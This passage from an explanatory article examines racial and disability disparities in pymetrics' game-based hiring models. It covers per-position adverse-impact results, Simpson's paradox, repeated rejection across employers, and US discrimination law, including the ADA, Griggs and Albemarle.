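
Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs:

| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Second job | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both jobs together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both jobs fall far short of the four-fifths rule, the first for Black applicants and the second for white applicants. The gap in each job is also far too large to be chance (z = 4.3). But the pooled ratio is exactly 1.0. A Black applicant rejected for the first job doesn't benefit from the higher selection rate for Black applicants in the second, because she didn't apply for that job.

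Pooling can even hide a gap that favors the same group at every employer, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose a warehouse passes 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and a bank passes 40% and 30%. At both, the Black pass rate is 0.75 times the white pass rate. If 300 Black and 100 white people apply to the warehouse, and 100 Black and 300 white people apply to the bank, then 210 of the 400 Black applicants pass and only 200 of the 400 white applicants do. Black applicants appear to have a slight advantage in the pooled figures because more of them applied where most people pass.

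### Results position by position

Under US guidelines, adverse impact is assessed job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. For the rest, they divided each racial group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and flagged the position if a ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They then corrected for the number of tests.

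| Group | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction | Group's applications that went to flagged positions | Extra recommendations at the top group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 39,986 (25.9%) | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 115,317 (14.7%) | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 2,081 (1.6%) | 647 |
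| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 5,232 (0.8%) | 1,519 |

The last two columns use the corrected results. The Asian total is larger than the Black total, although fewer positions were affected, because pymetrics received about five times as many applications from Asian people as from Black people.

Some reports of the study got these figures slightly wrong. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, a Fortune article (Lichtenberg, 2026), gave the 10.6% as a share of all 1,746 positions in the dataset. It is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for adverse impact on Black applicants, and the rate in the other 974 is unknown. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' own summary, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to positions with adverse impact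 against them. That figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one.

In the flagged positions, the gap between Black applicants and the top group averaged 29 percentage points (11,513 extra recommendations divided by 39,986 applications). For example, if 60% of the top group passed, about 31% of Black applicants did. The average gap for Asian applicants was 25 points. The true gaps are probably somewhat smaller, because a position is more likely to be flagged when chance has widened its gap.

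About 20 of the 82 affected positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications from Black candidates, so pymetrics could have removed most of the problem by fixing those 20. The company repeated its fairness check on real applicants and withdrew models that failed, but the study doesn't show how many of the 82 positions this check caught.

Stanford HAI explains why the pooled figures looked fine with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that a similar example was "roughly the pattern we found". The table suggests a simpler explanation. Only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants, so there were few strong reversals to cancel out the gaps elsewhere.

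Averaging across jobs is enough to explain the pooled result, even if no job favours Black applicants. If the gap is 29 percentage points in about a quarter of Black applicants' applications and zero in the rest, the average gap is about 7.5 points. With white applicants passing at 58.3%, the pooled ratio is 0.87, which satisfies the four-fifths rule.

### Differences by occupation and sex

Grouping the positions by occupation still hides most of the adverse impact:

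| Occupation | Average ratio, Black applicants | Positions flagged, Black applicants | Average ratio, Asian applicants | Positions flagged, Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.873 | 5 of 34 | 0.897 | 0 of 36 |
| Business and finance | 0.834 | 16 of 115 | 0.876 | 10 of 140 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.809 | 8 of 48 | 0.847 | 7 of 61 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.646 | 2 of 8 | 0.790 | 1 of 10 |
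| Legal | 0.821 | 2 of 11 | 0.816 | 1 of 12 |
| Sales | 0.937 | 2 of 64 | 0.874 | 1 of 68 |
| Office and administrative | 0.828 | 3 of 41 | 0.810 | 2 of 43 |
| Other | 0.843 | 0 of 26 | 0.927 | 1 of 28 |
| No occupation recorded | 0.838 | 44 of 425 | 0.875 | 24 of 485 |

Only architecture and engineering has an average below 0.8, and it includes very few positions. Black applicants fared best in sales, so the insurer in the earlier examples would have had a better chance than most employers of getting a model that treated them evenly. But more than half of the tested positions have no recorded occupation, so these comparisons are rough.

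The results were much better for sex than for race. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against women in 17 positions, or 1.75% of those they tested, and against men in one. Fewer than 1% of women's applications went to the affected positions. This supports pymetrics' claim that its search for fairer models worked, at least for sex. Race may have been harder because the models had to be fair to five groups at once, each with fewer people in the bias group.

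More adverse impact appears when applicants are grouped by both sex and race. About 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against them. Part of the increase comes from the method, because each group is compared with the one selected at the highest rate, and splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise that rate. Even so, thousands of applicants applied to positions that failed the adverse-impact test for these combined groups, which the 2020 auditors had agreed not to examine.

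### Small samples and many tests

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms. Even if no position had a real gap, about 2.5% of the 772, or 19, would show a significant gap against Black applicants. The number would be somewhat higher in practice because the comparison is always with the group that happened to do best. Requiring the ratio to be below 0.8 as well would remove some of these false alarms.

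The researchers corrected their results with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks them from least to most likely to be due to chance and sets a stricter standard for those at the top. With 772 tests, the tenth result would need a probability below 10/772 × 0.05, or about 0.00065, instead of the usual 0.05. The procedure is designed to keep false alarms to no more than 5% of the significant results on average. At that rate, about four of the 82 flagged positions would be mistakes.

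There were nearly as many Hispanic applicants as Black applicants, so if small samples were producing the result, the tests should have flagged a similar number of positions for both groups. Instead, they flagged six for Hispanic applicants and 82 for Black applicants.

Small samples can also hide real gaps. Suppose 100 white and 30 Black people apply for a position, and 58% of the white applicants pass. Even without the correction, the gap would be significant only if the Black pass rate fell to about 38%, a ratio of 0.65. The researchers therefore expect that they undercounted the affected positions, and also the affected people, since most applicants' race is missing. But the percentages could be too high or too low, because applicants who state their race may play differently from those who don't.

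Employers that audit one job at a time will often have very little data. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), for a different Harver product, covered fewer than 300 people. All 12 Asian applicants passed, the highest selection rate of any group, so the audit compared every other large enough group with them. The ratio of Black applicants' selection rate to Asian applicants' was 0.846. It would have been 0.93 if the audit had used Hispanic applicants, who had the next-highest rate among the groups compared.

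An employer with few people in each position could calculate the gap within each position and then average the results. This avoids Simpson's paradox and uses more data than any single position provides, but gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out. In the example of the two jobs, the average gap would be zero. An employer therefore needs both the average and the result for each position, with a warning about how uncertain the individual results are.

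### Replies and possible defences

Harver did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Lichtenberg. Marketplace, a US radio programme, couldn't reach pymetrics before publishing its report. Bana told the programme that the company tries to eliminate bias but still ends up with it.

The study's figures could be used to defend pymetrics. Nearly nine in ten of the positions tested for Black applicants were not flagged after correction. The average ratio for Black applicants across positions was 0.839, which is closer to the limit than the pooled 0.90. It is still better than the ratios for CV reviews and cognitive tests in pymetrics' white paper, although the figures aren't strictly comparable. Replacing the games with a worse method would not help Black applicants.

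Hiring without pymetrics isn't free of discrimination either. Bommasani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10.6%. The made-up applicants were meant to be equally appealing, so a gap showed that employers treated the names differently. The pymetrics models were not given names, and a gap in their results could come from differences in how applicants played the games.

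Some of the racial gaps may also reflect where people live. A global graduate scheme might attract mostly white applicants in London and mostly Asian applicants in India, and those in India might use different devices or have slower internet connections. The published tables don't separate US positions from others, so it is unclear how much this matters. Location could affect the Asian results more than the Black ones, since India was the second most common country.

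### Rejected everywhere

Twelve of pymetrics' games were the same for every position, and the company reused an applicant's results for 330 days. If an applicant rejected by one employer applied to another within that time, a new model usually scored her existing results.

Someone who applies to two companies using pymetrics gets the same score from both only when the companies use the same model. Lichtenberg's claim that the applicant gets "the same score, twice" leaves out this condition. The researchers found 42 models that more than one employer used, linking 142 pairs of employers, but very few applicants were scored by the same model at different companies. More often, two models scored the same gameplay with different weights. If both models rewarded quick reactions, an applicant who was interrupted during the dot game could lose points in both scores.

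To see whether this led to repeated rejection, the researchers compared what happened to applicants with a *baseline of independence*. This is the share of people who would be rejected everywhere if each result had nothing to do with the others. For an applicant to k positions, it is:

chance of no recommendation = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

Here s₁ to sₖ are the positions' selection rates. If three positions recommend 50%, 60% and 70% of their applicants, the chance of failing at all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. The researchers calculated this chance for the positions each person had applied to, and averaged the results.

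At every number of applications, more people were rejected by every position they applied to than the baseline predicted. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants and the results were independent, about 3% of people would be rejected by all four positions and 0.02% by all ten. The difference was far too large to be due to chance.

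The number of people involved was small, however. About 84% of applicants applied to only one pymetrics position, and 522 people, or 0.02%, applied to exactly ten. The 4% of those 522 who were rejected from all ten come to about 21 people, and the 10% rejected from all four positions come to about 3,600. placementist's *Fear-farming the Stanford AI hiring study*, an article on a recruiter's website, concludes that the "rejected everywhere" story barely exists in the data. That is a fair description of these four years at pymetrics, but more than 530,000 people applied to at least two positions, and repeated rejection would become more common if more employers used the same vendor.

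### Whether the vendor is the cause

An applicant's results at different employers can be correlated even without a shared vendor, because some applicants are stronger than others. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance of passing at any employer, the other half have a 40% chance, and each employer runs its own test. The average selection rate is 60%, so the baseline predicts that 2.6% of people will fail at all four employers they apply to. In fact 6.6% would, almost all of them from the weaker half. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that without a measure of applicants' quality, they can't say whether the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

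People also stop applying once they find work. Someone a model recommends early may get a job and never reach ten applications, which leaves a larger share of unsuccessful people among those who do. The baseline doesn't account for this, so repeated rejection would look more common than expected even if the vendor played no part.

To support their view that the vendor matters, the researchers applied the same calculation to the experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which companies did not share a single screening system. The baseline predicted that 33.3% of the made-up applicants who applied four times would get no callback, and 28.9% got none. Across all numbers of applications, the differences between predicted and actual rates were no larger than chance would produce. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive to screening by one vendor.

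This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had no strong or weak candidates to agree on. Real applicants differ in strength, so careful employers using separate methods would often reject the same people. A better comparison would follow real applicants who took different vendors' tests.

The researchers also ran a simulation to see what would happen if people applied more widely. They picked 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics score them with 495 of its models. Only 939 could be scored, because the company had changed its software over the years. None was rejected by every model, and the person with the fewest recommendations got them from 52 models, or about 11%.

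This result is good news for pymetrics, because its models clearly didn't all favour the same kind of person. But nobody applies to 495 jobs, and the 52 models that favoured this person may have been for jobs she couldn't do or didn't want. So for each person, the researchers also considered only the models whose applicants overlapped with the applicants to the jobs she had applied for. This narrower set contained 145 models on average, while people in the sample had actually been assessed by an average of only 1.23.

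The researchers drew at random from these sets and found that people would need to apply to 25 positions before fewer than 0.1% were rejected everywhere. If rejections were independent, ten would be enough. The simulation avoids the problem of successful people dropping out, since every person had a score from every model, but it doesn't separate the vendor's influence from real differences between applicants.

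The 25 is also an average, and the least fortunate applicants would need to apply to many more positions. If the person with 52 recommendations applied to 25 positions chosen at random from all 495 models, she would still have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendations.

### Other vendors and later years

Bommasani and colleagues mention that a large share of big employers use HireVue to show how much one vendor can affect the job market, but they had no data from HireVue. placementist objects that the public debate applied a finding about one game-based tool to all hiring software. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other methods, such as CV screening.

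Two of the study's lessons apply to other vendors. Pooling can hide differences at any vendor with many clients, because the problem comes from the arithmetic. Any vendor that reuses an applicant's test results also reuses the errors in them. It is not known how often other vendors' models have adverse impact or reject the same people repeatedly.

The records also end in December 2022. If Harver's later audits of pymetrics pool jobs, as the 2023 audit did, they can't show whether the problem has continued. Rishi Bommasani told Smith that vendors should measure adverse impact for each model and that employers should ask for the results before buying.

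### Whether employers' choices caused the gaps

The study can't tie the racial gaps to employers' choice of good employees because the researchers had no information about who made up the in-groups or how pymetrics developed its models. Descriptions of the in-groups also vary. The study describes them as current employees in the role, which placementist takes to mean that they weren't top performers, but BABL AI and the 2020 auditors say that employers chose top performers.

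Bana told Smith that the study has no causal evidence, but she guessed that some of the behaviour the games record acts as a stand-in for race. She added that the employees used for training probably weren't very diverse. Both could be true. The games alone can't explain the results, because most of the games were the same across positions and most positions were not flagged. Something else must have differed between positions, such as the model or the people who applied.

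The applicants are probably part of the explanation, given the test before deployment. If pymetrics followed its usual procedure, every model had an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on the bias group before it went live. That group included about 2,000 people from each racial group, enough to reveal an average gap of 29 points. Either the real applicants differed from the bias group in ways that affected their scores, or some models didn't go through the standard test. The employer's choice could still have contributed, because it helped determine which differences between applicants affected their scores.

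Comparing positions that shared a model could have helped show whether the adverse impact came from the model, the applicants or chance. pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions, an average of about three positions per model. Positions that share a model also share its in group. Adverse impact in only one of those positions would suggest that the applicants or chance were the likely cause, while adverse impact in all of them would suggest a problem with the model. The published results don't include this comparison.

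The researchers could also score the same people with every model, as they did in their simulation. If 3.6% of the 939 people in it were Black, like applicants overall, there were only about 34 Black people, too few to measure each model's impact ratio. Scoring the same 2,000 Black and 2,000 white applicants with every model would show which models produced a gap even when the applicants didn't change. To trace that gap to the employer, researchers would also need to know who was in the in group and what the model looked like before pymetrics adjusted it for fairness.

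The researchers can no longer do this with the data they had. Their access ended on 31 December 2025, and the agreement required them to delete the records within 24 hours.

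## Applicants whose disability affects how they play

The fairness checks described so far compared applicants by sex and race but not by disability, even though a disability can greatly change how someone plays.

### What the score picks up

Suppose someone with a hand tremor applies to the insurer. In the dot game, she recognises a red dot as quickly as the average player but takes 160 milliseconds longer to press the key. The software records only the total time. If the average player takes 450 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 80, she takes 610 and is two standard deviations slower than average.

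In a model that gives reaction time a weight of −0.6, this lowers her total by 1.2, which could easily move her off the in group's side of the boundary. If another employer's staff happen to play slowly, its model might give reaction time a weight of +0.6, and her tremor would raise her total by 1.2. Neither result has anything to do with selling insurance. If the game allows only a short time for each press, some of her presses will also arrive too late and count as misses, as if her attention had lapsed.

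Her speed would matter more in a job sorting parcels on a moving belt. Even there, tapping a key is different from lifting a parcel, and she might use equipment at work that she didn't have when she played the game.

People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) tend to miss more signals in a go/no-go game and to press more often when they shouldn't. A poor score may accurately reflect how well they concentrate on a dull, repetitive task, but the job may not require that kind of concentration. A security officer who watches X-ray images of luggage for hours needs it, but an insurance agent spends the day talking to customers, and someone who drifts off during the game may have no trouble listening to them. The score may also depend on whether an applicant who takes medication had taken it before playing.

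Games that ask players to name the emotion in a face raise the same problem for some autistic applicants. A low score could matter for a carer whose patients can't speak, but hardly for someone who checks claims forms. Sales is in between, because an agent has to notice when a customer is confused but can also listen and ask questions. These are average tendencies, and plenty of autistic people read faces well.

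### Why comparison with incumbents makes it harder

If 1% of the insurer's agents were autistic, an in group of 75 drawn at random would include no autistic agents 47% of the time and would rarely include more than two. Many employers will have fewer disabled staff to draw on. In the United States, disabled people are about half as likely as others to be in the labour force and about twice as likely to be unemployed, according to *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group.

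Including one successful autistic agent wouldn't help much, since the other 74 would outweigh her and another autistic person might play differently. Adding a group average for disabled people wouldn't help either. An agent with a tremor presses late and an agent with ADHD may press too soon, so their average could look ordinary but describe neither of them.

Fairness tests by sex and race can't detect the problem. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 20 of each have a disability that makes them fail the games. If 55% of the other applicants pass, 539 men and 539 women pass. The impact ratio for sex is 1.0, even though all 40 disabled applicants failed.

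A vendor could recruit disabled volunteers and test its models on them. It would need a good number of people with each kind of impairment, because in a combined figure, good results from wheelchair users could hide the fact that blind people can't play the game at all.

### Research with disabled test-takers

Luria and her co-authors asked 17 disabled people to try up to eight simulated hiring tests, including several games, and then interviewed each of them for an hour. Eleven were hourly workers or likely to seek hourly work, and six were lawyers or law students. Many had more than one disability. The sessions ran from November 2023 to May 2024 and used two test-preparation websites, which showed participants their scores.

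| Test | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention game with arrows pointing left or right | 7 with vision disabilities | One could complete it |
| Mental arithmetic game | 7 with vision disabilities | Two completed it, scoring in the 1st and 3rd percentiles |
| Written workplace scenarios | 7 with cognitive disabilities | One couldn't complete it; three scored below the 10th percentile, the others in the 22nd, 67th and 72nd |
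| Naming emotions in photographs | All 17 | 15 completed it, with an average accuracy of 31.2 out of 100 |

The results for vision are the most convincing because the cause is plain. Most of the blind and low-vision participants said that their screen readers, which read a screen aloud, couldn't interpret the tests. One blind participant managed the balloon game by using text-recognition software and then simulating mouse clicks on the buttons. That takes skill and could distort the score. A player who finds every click an effort may collect her money sooner, which the model would count as caution.

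The emotion scores are harder to interpret because the study had no comparison group of people without disabilities, so the test may have been hard for everyone. Luria and colleagues didn't intend the results to represent disabled people in general, and they couldn't confirm that the practice tests matched the ones employers use. Their study shows that such barriers exist, but not how common they are.

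Participants often called the games "silly" and found them visually distracting. One said it "felt like it was a test of, 'how disabled are you?'" A few thought the tests could reduce bias for people whose disability didn't affect their performance. Some also thought it could be useful to take part remotely and in their own time, provided people supervised the process. *Disqualified by Disability* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2026), a later conference paper by four of the report's six authors, also uses qualitative research to study the same kinds of test.

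Vendors can argue that games help applicants who struggle with reading, and the 2024 study gives this some indirect support. Luria and her co-authors suggest written scenarios as an alternative to games, but five of the seven participants with cognitive disabilities either couldn't complete the written test, which had 18 scenarios with four possible actions each, or scored in the bottom quarter. A deaf participant, whose first language was American Sign Language, said that signed instructions might have been clearer than English ones. A game with few words could well be easier for these people, though it may still shut out blind applicants. To find out whether it is easier, researchers would have to give the same people a game and a written test of the same skill.

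### What the Americans with Disabilities Act requires

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may not use a test that screens out a disabled person because of the disability, unless it can show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because the Act protects individuals as well as groups, the applicant with the tremor wouldn't need to show that the games reject disabled people more often than others, only that they screened her out because of it. A model can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule for sex and race and still violate the Act.

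The Act also has a rule for people with impaired "sensory, manual, or speaking skills". The employer must choose and give the test so that the result reflects what the test is said to measure and not the impairment, unless the test measures the impaired skill. This would protect the applicant with the tremor if the insurer said the dot game measured attention. The rule is harder to apply to a fit score, which measures similarity to the insurer's agents. But an insurer that relied on similarity alone would struggle to show the score was job-related.

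Employers must also make reasonable accommodation for an applicant's known limitations unless this would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. In practice, the applicant usually has to ask for it.

In May 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) published guidance on how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. One example was a memory game with a pass mark of 90%. A blind applicant would fail because she couldn't see the game, even if she had an excellent memory and could do the job. The EEOC removed the guidance from its website in January 2025. The guidance was never binding, and its removal didn't change the Act.

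The agency has also stopped investigating charges based on disparate impact. In November 2025, a federal judge dismissed an Amazon driver's challenge to that decision (Bloomberg Law, *EEOC Wins Dismissal of Amazon Worker’s Disparate Impact Lawsuit*, 2025). Applicants with such claims may have to pursue them in court without the agency's help.

### When a game becomes a medical examination

Before making a job offer, an employer may ask whether an applicant can do particular tasks, but may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination. It can't defend an examination at that stage by showing that the results predict performance. After a conditional offer, it may require an examination if everyone entering the same kind of job must take one, but by then it is too late to use the results to decide whom to interview.

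Long-standing EEOC guidance lists several factors for deciding whether a test is a medical examination, including whether a health professional gives or interprets it, whether its purpose is to reveal an impairment, and whether it normally takes place in a medical setting. By most of these factors, a memory game that an applicant plays at home is not one.

However, courts can consider more than the employer's purpose. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), the federal appeals court that covers Illinois ruled that a personality questionnaire was a medical examination, even though the employer used it to choose managers and no psychologist interpreted the results. Its designers intended it partly to reveal mental illness, and its use hurt the prospects of people with mental disabilities.

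It is less clear whether hiring games are medical tests. Clinicians use tasks much like go/no-go to assess people for ADHD, but that doesn't make every use of such a task medical. In its 2022 guidance, the EEOC took a similar view of personality tests. It explained that asking whether friends would call an applicant optimistic was not a question about disability, even if the answer might be related to depression. It added that such a test could still unlawfully screen out someone with depression.

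A test that closely follows a diagnostic one is more likely to count as medical. On 6 October 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Emotify, a test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. Its vendor, Criteria, also sells the Cognify games. ACLU (2026) says Emotify closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and is therefore probably a medical examination or a question about disability. Criteria could reply that Emotify measures a skill some jobs need and doesn't diagnose anyone. That reply would help if Emotify counts as an ordinary selection test, but not if it counts as a medical examination.

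### The complaints against Aon

The ACLU had already challenged Aon, a large consultancy whose hiring tests include a memory game called gridChallenge. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (May 2024) asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, to investigate Aon for marketing its tests as "bias-free".

In gridChallenge, the applicant memorises the positions and order of highlighted shapes, does a distracting task such as judging whether a pattern is symmetrical, and then recalls the shapes. The game measures *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. The complaint cites several meta-analyses in which autistic people scored lower than others on tests of working memory. It is plausible that they would also score lower on gridChallenge, but the complaint has no results from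 the game. The ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) state that it is unknown whether Aon or its clients had analysed the game's effect on disabled people. A worker with a weak working memory may also do a job well by taking notes, which the game doesn't measure.

The ACLU has more direct evidence about ADEPT-15, Aon's personality questionnaire. One of its statements, "I do better when things are consistent and predictable", resembles one in a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for autism, "I prefer to do things the same way over and over again". The ADEPT-15 scale for awareness of other people's feelings had a retest correlation of only 0.44 over two weeks, although Aon advises employers not to buy tests below 0.7.

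In its published materials, Aon defends its tests as objective and designed to keep differences by disability small. It also describes a case in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who didn't. That is better evidence than most vendors offer, but it combines every kind of disability and leaves out people who chose not to report one.

It is unclear what the Federal Trade Commission did with the complaint. The ACLU also filed a charge with the EEOC for a biracial autistic applicant. He appears to be Dustin Jones, who sued Aon and the sales company MarketStar in an Illinois federal court on 3 December 2025, after the EEOC dismissed his charge and told him he could sue. His *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that gridChallenge and ADEPT-15 screen out disabled people and amount to medical examinations. The *Karraker* ruling binds that court, which could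 help him with the medical-examination claim.

Jones's own rejection may be harder to link to the tests. He took both on 13 February 2023, six days after applying for a sales engineer job. He also had interviews, which he thought went well, and heard nothing after 27 February. If the interviews came after the tests, his scores didn't eliminate him at the first stage, and he would need evidence that the scores influenced the final decision. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on any of his claims.

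### Which accommodations work

The pymetrics games have built-in settings for colour-blindness and dyslexia, according to Wilson and colleagues. A colour-blind setting is close to ideal for the dot game, because it replaces red and green with colours the player can tell apart without changing the rest of the task. A dyslexia setting can make instructions easier to read, but does little for someone who has difficulty with the game itself. The 2020 audit didn't test whether either setting gave players comparable scores.

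Extra time helps only when the difficulty is a time limit. One of the websites in the 2024 study let users request 25% more time, and the other offered no accommodations. The extra time would help someone who reads slowly finish the written scenarios. It would not help the applicant with the tremor in the dot game, where the software measures how long each press takes. The vendor could instead time her on a few simple presses first and subtract the delay caused by her tremor. On Tower of London, extra time might let her finish, but the model would still compare her time per move with that of employees without her impairment.

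She could also skip the dot game. If pymetrics filled the gap with median values, as it did when preparing its training data, skipping the game would neither help nor harm her much, and her score would depend on the other eleven. But its analyses allowed for no more than two missing games, so this wouldn't work for a blind applicant who could play only a few.

The employer needs to assess her another way, such as through an interview or a sample of her work. The insurer could have her advise an actor playing a customer, which would probably be a better test of her selling than the games. Employers don't always agree to requests for accommodations. According to National Law Review, a deaf employee of the software company Intuit alleged in a complaint about a HireVue video interview that she had asked for human captioning and been refused.

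Applicants also have to know that they need an accommodation. Someone with ADHD may not realise that a game about coloured dots measures attention until she has finished it. Aon told candidates in its guide that there was "no possibility of bias" in its online tests. Several pages later, it said that disabled people could ask the employer for special arrangements, but it mentioned only difficulties such as visual or motor impairments. In the 2024 study, participants who looked for information about accommodations couldn't find any. On pymetrics, playing without a needed accommodation could also affect later applications that reused the same gameplay.

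An applicant who asks for the other route also has to reveal a disability to an employer that hasn't yet met her. The insurer could avoid this by offering everyone that route without requiring a reason. If 2% of its 2,404 applicants chose it, that would mean about 48 extra interviews or work samples. The number could be much higher if applicants thought this route was easier, so the insurer would need to make it about as demanding as the games.

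## What the law asks of an employer's definition

US law lets employers define a good employee largely as they like until their hiring test rejects one group far more often than another. A court can then ask whether the test is related to the job, which can lead it to examine how the employer chose the people whose data trained the model.

The main federal law on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that it bans more than intentional discrimination. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test, and both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. The Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. In 1991, Congress added this kind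 of claim, called disparate impact, to the statute.

### Three steps

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is a Justice Department opinion that attacks the way agencies apply this law, but it sets out the same three steps as the law's defenders:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
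2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A fit score makes part of the first step easier for applicants. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court required workers to identify the practice that caused a disparity, not just show that the workforce was imbalanced. An interviewer's habits are hard to isolate, but a games stage gives every applicant a score and applies a cut-off. The applicant probably doesn't have to work out which of 64 features lowered her score, because the statute lets a court treat elements that can't be separated as one practice.

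Getting the figures is harder because a rejected applicant knows only her own result and the vendor holds the rest. Most pymetrics applicants also never stated their race. Different positions may use different models, so a gap at one employer proves little about another.

At the third step, software makes alternatives easy to find. Suppose the insurer's vendor already has two models that identify the insurer's good agents equally well, and the insurer uses the one that passes fewer women. The insurer would struggle to explain why it refused the other.

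Challenging the definition itself is much harder at this step. Suppose a rejected applicant proposes a model trained on agents whose customers renew their policies, instead of those who sell the most. Her model will be worse at recognising top sellers, so it is less effective by the insurer's measure, even if it would find agents who serve customers better. She would have to persuade the court to judge both models by something other than the insurer's definition. The Office of Legal Counsel would make this harder still, because in its view an applicant should lose if the cost or effectiveness of her alternative is reasonably debatable.

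### Proving that the test is related to the job

A court is most likely to examine the employer's idea of a good employee at the second step. The leading case is *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), about a North Carolina paper mill that required applicants for its skilled jobs to pass two ability tests. A few months before the trial, the mill hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests predicted performance. Staff at the mill compared current employees' test scores with rankings by their supervisors, who had considered employees in pairs and decided which one did the better job.

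The Supreme Court found the study inadequate. There was, it wrote, "no way of knowing precisely what criteria of job performance the supervisors were considering". One supervisor might have valued speed and another obedience. The Court had other objections too, and a model trained on chosen employees could run into each of them:

| The Court's objection in *Albemarle* | How an employer using hiring games could repeat the fault |
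|---|---|
| Supervisors ranked employees by a vague standard | Managers name good employees from memory |
| The study covered experienced white workers, but many applicants were young, inexperienced or not white | The in group consists of long-serving staff, nearly all from one group |
| The study looked mainly at jobs near the top of the ladder, but the tests also screened beginners | The insurer trains the model on senior agents and uses it to hire trainees |
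| Scores matched the rankings in some jobs but not in others | The employer relies on results from a different job |

The first fault, a vague standard, is more serious in a hiring game than it was at the mill. The mill used the rankings only to check tests that already existed. A pymetrics model learns from the list of good employees, so a vague standard for choosing them affects the score itself.

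*Albemarle* doesn't ban supervisors' opinions. An insurer would be in a much better position if it gave its supervisors a written standard, asked several of them to rate each agent separately, and kept the rating forms.

The most detailed federal rules on this are in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence that a test is valid, as Raghavan and colleagues explain. *Content validity* means that the test resembles the work, as a coding exercise does for a programmer. *Construct validity* means that it measures a characteristic the job requires, such as leadership. *Criterion validity* means that scores correlate with job performance.

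Clicking on red dots doesn't resemble selling insurance, so the insurer can't rely on content validity. Construct validity isn't promising either, because a fit score measures similarity to certain employees rather than any one characteristic. That leaves criterion validity, for which the insurer has to show that scores are related to important parts of the work, not just that the model can identify the in group.

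Under the Guidelines, employers should also consider possible bias in a measure of performance, both when they choose it and when they apply it. Because subjective evaluations can be biased, employers should carefully design rating methods and instructions to supervisors. They should check every measure, including sales figures, for anything that would unfairly raise or lower one group's results, and take particular care when groups differ significantly in measured performance. An insurer that gave most of its Black agents poor territories would therefore have to address that before using sales to measure performance.

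Under the Guidelines, an employer can use measures such as production rate, lateness, absence and length of service without a full job analysis if it shows that they matter to its business. But lateness and length of service can reflect poverty or a bad manager as easily as poor work.

Two of the statistical rules are especially relevant to small in groups. One warns against choosing a few measures out of many, or calculating the best weights for a test from a single sample, because both make a test look better than it is. The recommended safeguards are a large sample or cross-validation. pymetrics cross-validated its models, but only to see whether they recognised more of the in group.

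Under the other rule, a test generally counts as related to performance if its scores correlate with performance at the 0.05 significance level. With 150 agents, a correlation of about 0.16 would be enough, although scores would then account for less than 3% of the variation in sales. The Guidelines call for closer review when a large study finds only a weak correlation and the test has a large adverse impact.

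Raghavan and colleagues report that many psychologists disagree with the Guidelines' view of validity but broadly agree that employers must validate tests somehow. The American Psychological Association's principles for hiring tests also use a different definition of bias, under which a test is biased if its predictions for a group are systematically too high or too low. The principles explicitly reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes.

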